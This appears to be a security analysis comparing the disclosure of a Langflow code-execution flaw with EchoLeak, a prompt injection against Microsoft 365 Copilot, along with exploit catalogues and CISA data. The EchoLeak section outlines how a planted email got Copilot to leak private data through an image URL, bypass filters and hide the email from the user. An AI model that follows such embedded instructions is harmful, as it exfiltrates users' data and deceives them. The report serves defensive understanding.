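Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents from visual blocks. In February 2025, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that a Langflow server would run code sent by someone who hadn't logged in, an attack that doesn't involve a language model.

*Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) gives a timeline of the disclosure. Horizon3 reported the Langflow flaw through GitHub on 22 February and tried three more channels before DataStax, a company that backs Langflow, replied on 26 February. The developers added a fix to the code on 5 March but didn't release it until 31 March. Because Langflow's code is public, an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the fix 26 days before the release.

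Getting an identifier took more than three weeks. Horizon3 asked MITRE for one on 10 March and was still waiting on 2 April, when it asked VulnCheck instead. VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-3248 the next day. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), lists 7 April as the publication date.

Someone else published an exploit on 9 April, and Horizon3 responded the same day with full details and a test for Nuclei, the open-source scanner. The test tries to make the server run a command and checks whether the output comes back, so a positive result is direct evidence that the flaw is exploitable. Horizon3's advisory, *H3-2025-0025*, also links to a module for Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing exploits.

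Horizon3's customers could test for the flaw from 28 February, 40 days before the public could. Early access is a good reason to buy the product, and it gives companies like Horizon3 an incentive to find such flaws. But it also means that private tests sometimes exist before the first public one.

CISA initially judged that nobody had exploited the flaw and that an attack would be hard to automate, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). It later reversed both judgements. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May and gave federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*. A company that had watched the CVE records and run the Nuclei test could have acted almost four weeks before CISA's warning.

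That is about as well as the system can be expected to work, but it still depended on people upgrading. Sunkavally found more than 500 Langflow servers exposed to the internet when the test came out, though not all were necessarily vulnerable.

Earlier records for Langflow were less useful. Sunkavally considered four previous critical CVEs "questionable" because Langflow deliberately lets any logged-in user run code, and those reports seemed to assume that the attacker had a login or that the owner had turned logins off. A count of Langflow's critical CVEs would still include them.

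### Copilot: a public record but no matching test

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

In the EchoLeak attack, an email to an employee contained instructions disguised as normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's app then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past a prompt injection filter, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of websites the app could load images from.

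Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Gruss thought the process took unusually long, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

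Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, the day Aim announced its findings (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). The discoverers' account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025), is dated 31 May, which may be when Aim prepared the page.

| Stage | Langflow | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the supplier | 22 February 2025 | January 2025 |
| First fix | 5 March, in the public code | April, incomplete |
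| Fix available to users | 31 March, in version 1.3.0 | May, on Microsoft's servers |
| Public CVE record | 7 April | 11 June |
| Public test | 9 April | None for this exact flaw |
| On CISA's exploited list | 5 May | No |

The Copilot record is also much less informative. It is tagged "exclusively hosted service" and has only a dash in the version field. Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, a broad category for injection flaws, so CIRCL's list of prompt-injection records omits one of the best-known prompt injections. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, and NIST scored it at 7.5. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published the notice only for transparency because it had already fixed the flaw.

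Several published resources resemble a test for EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot. Promptfoo's *EchoLeak Zero-Click Data Exfiltration* is a catalogue entry based on Reddy and Gujral's paper. It describes the attack, gives an example of the output and notes that no independent reproduction is documented. garak's probe for data leaks through images is based on a demonstration against a different product, Google's Gemini in Colab. The matching detector checks the model's reply for one pattern of image link and cites a Bing Chat case from 2023. It might have missed the Copilot attack, which used a different link format, and it cannot determine whether an app would load the image.

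EIP's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page from a site that tracks exploits, lists four entries as public exploits for EchoLeak. According to the site's AI-written summaries, two are copies of the same scripts for checking logs and settings, and one is a written analysis. The fourth is a general test for chatbots. It opens the chatbot in a browser and checks whether the page contacts an address the tester controls. This is a good way to detect this kind of leak, but it doesn't reproduce EchoLeak.

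Even a faithful test may be impossible to validate after the vendor changes the system. Anyone can install an old copy of Langflow and confirm that the Nuclei test detects the flaw, but nobody outside Microsoft can run the January 2025 version of Copilot. If a new test does not detect the flaw in today's Copilot, outsiders cannot tell whether the fix worked or the test never did.

The retailer can still learn from the case. Its list of routes includes replies in the chat window, but the team may have assumed a reply goes only to the customer. If the chat page loads images from outside addresses, a planted leaflet could cause a reply to send the customer's details to an attacker without using the email tool. The team should add a test that monitors the browser's outgoing requests, or block outside images.

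### What attackers are known to have exploited

CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is probably the best public evidence of attacks on AI software. The security company Expel counted 11 AI-related entries between May 2025 and August 2026. Six are for Langflow and two are for LiteLLM, which connects applications to different model providers. Ray and MLflow, tools for running and tracking machine-learning work, have one each. The last is for Trivy, a general security scanner, which Expel includes because of its connection to LiteLLM.

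Ten of the 11 entries date from March 2026 or later. This may reflect increasing attacks on these tools, more AI software to target, or more attention from defenders.

Expel describes nine of the flaws, none of which is a prompt injection. Eight are familiar programming errors, such as missing logins, database injection and failures to check permissions, and the ninth is malicious code inserted into Trivy. CISA has noted no attacks for the prompt-injection records at the top of CIRCL's list, and at most a published working example of an exploit.

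Expel also reports that only 4.2% of AI vulnerabilities show evidence of exploitation. However, it found such evidence for 33 of the more than 1,250 CVEs it tracks, which is about 2.6%. The 4.2% seems to cover only the ten tools that Expel examined in detail, which have 770 CVEs in total in its summary table (33/770 is 4.3%).

The 33 may not be a full count either. Expel lists exactly three exploited vulnerabilities for nine of the tools and six for Langflow, which suggests that it picked the top few for each. But Expel's "exploit evidence" includes published demonstrations and high scores on EPSS, a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Only nine of the 33, or about 1.2% of the 770, are on CISA's list.

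The LangChain bug in the retailer's inventory, CVE-2025-68664, is among the 33 and has an EPSS score of 41%. It isn't among the 11 entries from CISA's list, but that is no reason to delay the upgrade.

EPSS scores can be especially misleading for hosted products. GCVE lists a score of 7.2% for the Copilot flaw on 16 November 2026, higher than about 94% of all vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier, so an attacker couldn't exploit it in the next 30 days unless the fix had failed.

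### Conflicting claims and commercial interests

The evidence on OpenClaw's one-click flaw shows how hard it can be to tell whether an attack has happened. KELA's *OpenClaw or OpenFlaw?* says that an investigation of "underground chatter" found active exploitation. But MITRE describes a researcher's demonstration, and the flaw isn't in Expel's table of CISA entries. Expel gives the flaw an EPSS score of 8% and says that OpenClaw was being exploited less than earlier in the year.

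These accounts could all be true, since criminals may have used the flaw against a few people without CISA having enough evidence to list it. But people who discuss an exploit on a criminal forum haven't necessarily used it, and KELA makes the claim on a page promoting its report.

Most of the other companies in these cases also sell security products. Gruss said that anyone putting AI agents into a company should be "terrified", while Aim was offering clients protection against attacks like EchoLeak. Expel's low exploitation figure is more reassuring, but its warning that customers can't rely on scanners alone also promotes its own security monitoring business. These interests don't make the findings false, and Sunkavally's timeline, for instance, matches the dates in the official record. Claims about how common attacks are deserve more suspicion, because outsiders usually can't see the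 data behind them.

Reddy and Gujral, who have no product to sell, also overstate when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. They report no evidence that an attacker ever used it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in "a dozen different products". It is easier to defend the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first known attack on an AI agent that needed no click from the victim.

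### Which kind of flaw each catalogue tests

Nuclei, Metasploit and Tencent's scanner check for conventional bugs like the one in Langflow, so a team that ran only Nuclei would learn almost nothing about planted leaflets. PyRIT, garak and Inspect Evals' security tests mainly cover responses to hostile text, and garak alone would probably find none of the 11 flaws in Expel's table.

AVID lists the Langflow bug as well, but an entry there doesn't guarantee that a test exists.

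Conventional bugs and prompt injection can also combine. Expel warns that attackers can use prompt injection to trigger some of LangChain's conventional bugs, because text from the model may reach the faulty code. The OpenClaw cases also mix the two, with hidden instructions in a web page leading to commands on a computer. A team that assigns conventional bugs to one group and prompt injection to another should make somebody responsible for attacks that combine them.

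The exploitation data supports checking software versions and login requirements first. Attackers can use the same method to take over any exposed server that doesn't require a login, and the attack is easy to automate. The data doesn't justify skipping tests of model behaviour, because attacks on model behaviour are much less likely to appear in it.

### Why some attacks leave no public record

An attack on a Langflow server involves an unusual request to a known address, which a defender can look for in the logs. The EchoLeak email, by contrast, looked like ordinary business correspondence. It included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The stolen data left through one of Microsoft's own services, and a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

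Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. Microsoft was in the best position to check, but outsiders can't verify the claim or find out how thoroughly it searched. CISA's "none" for exploitation is similarly limited, because it reflects what CISA knew in June 2025. CISA initially entered "none" for Langflow too.

Some leaks never become CVE records. Checkmarx, a security company, found a similar leak in Microsoft Copilot Chat, but Microsoft didn't commit to fixing it because the company didn't consider it a vulnerability. Willison describes reports of leaks in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, including one a researcher posted on Twitter. A team that searches only CVE will probably miss such cases, though people who follow the right blogs and accounts may hear of them.

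The cases that become public tend to involve popular products. ATLAS had four case studies on OpenClaw within weeks of it going viral. Horizon3's researchers chose to examine Langflow because it was popular, and they noticed something suspicious within minutes of opening its code. The same flaw in a less popular tool might have gone undiscovered for years because nobody was looking.

Raw counts are a poor guide to which product is safer. Suppose one tool has 100,000 installations and 50 reported break-ins, and another has 1,000 installations and one reported break-in. The first has 50 times as many reported break-ins but half the rate. Langflow's six entries on CISA's list might reflect poor security, many exposed servers or strong interest from researchers, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

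Attention also affects which flaws defenders can detect. Expel checked whether three leading commercial scanners had published tests for AI vulnerabilities. The published tests covered 94% of those on CISA's list, but only 60% of the 33 with exploit evidence and 22% of those for Hugging Face's software. Actual coverage may be higher, because Qualys, one of the scanner companies, rarely publishes its identifiers. Defenders without a test for a flaw are less likely to notice attacks that use it, so the flaw is less likely to appear in the next count of exploited vulnerabilities.
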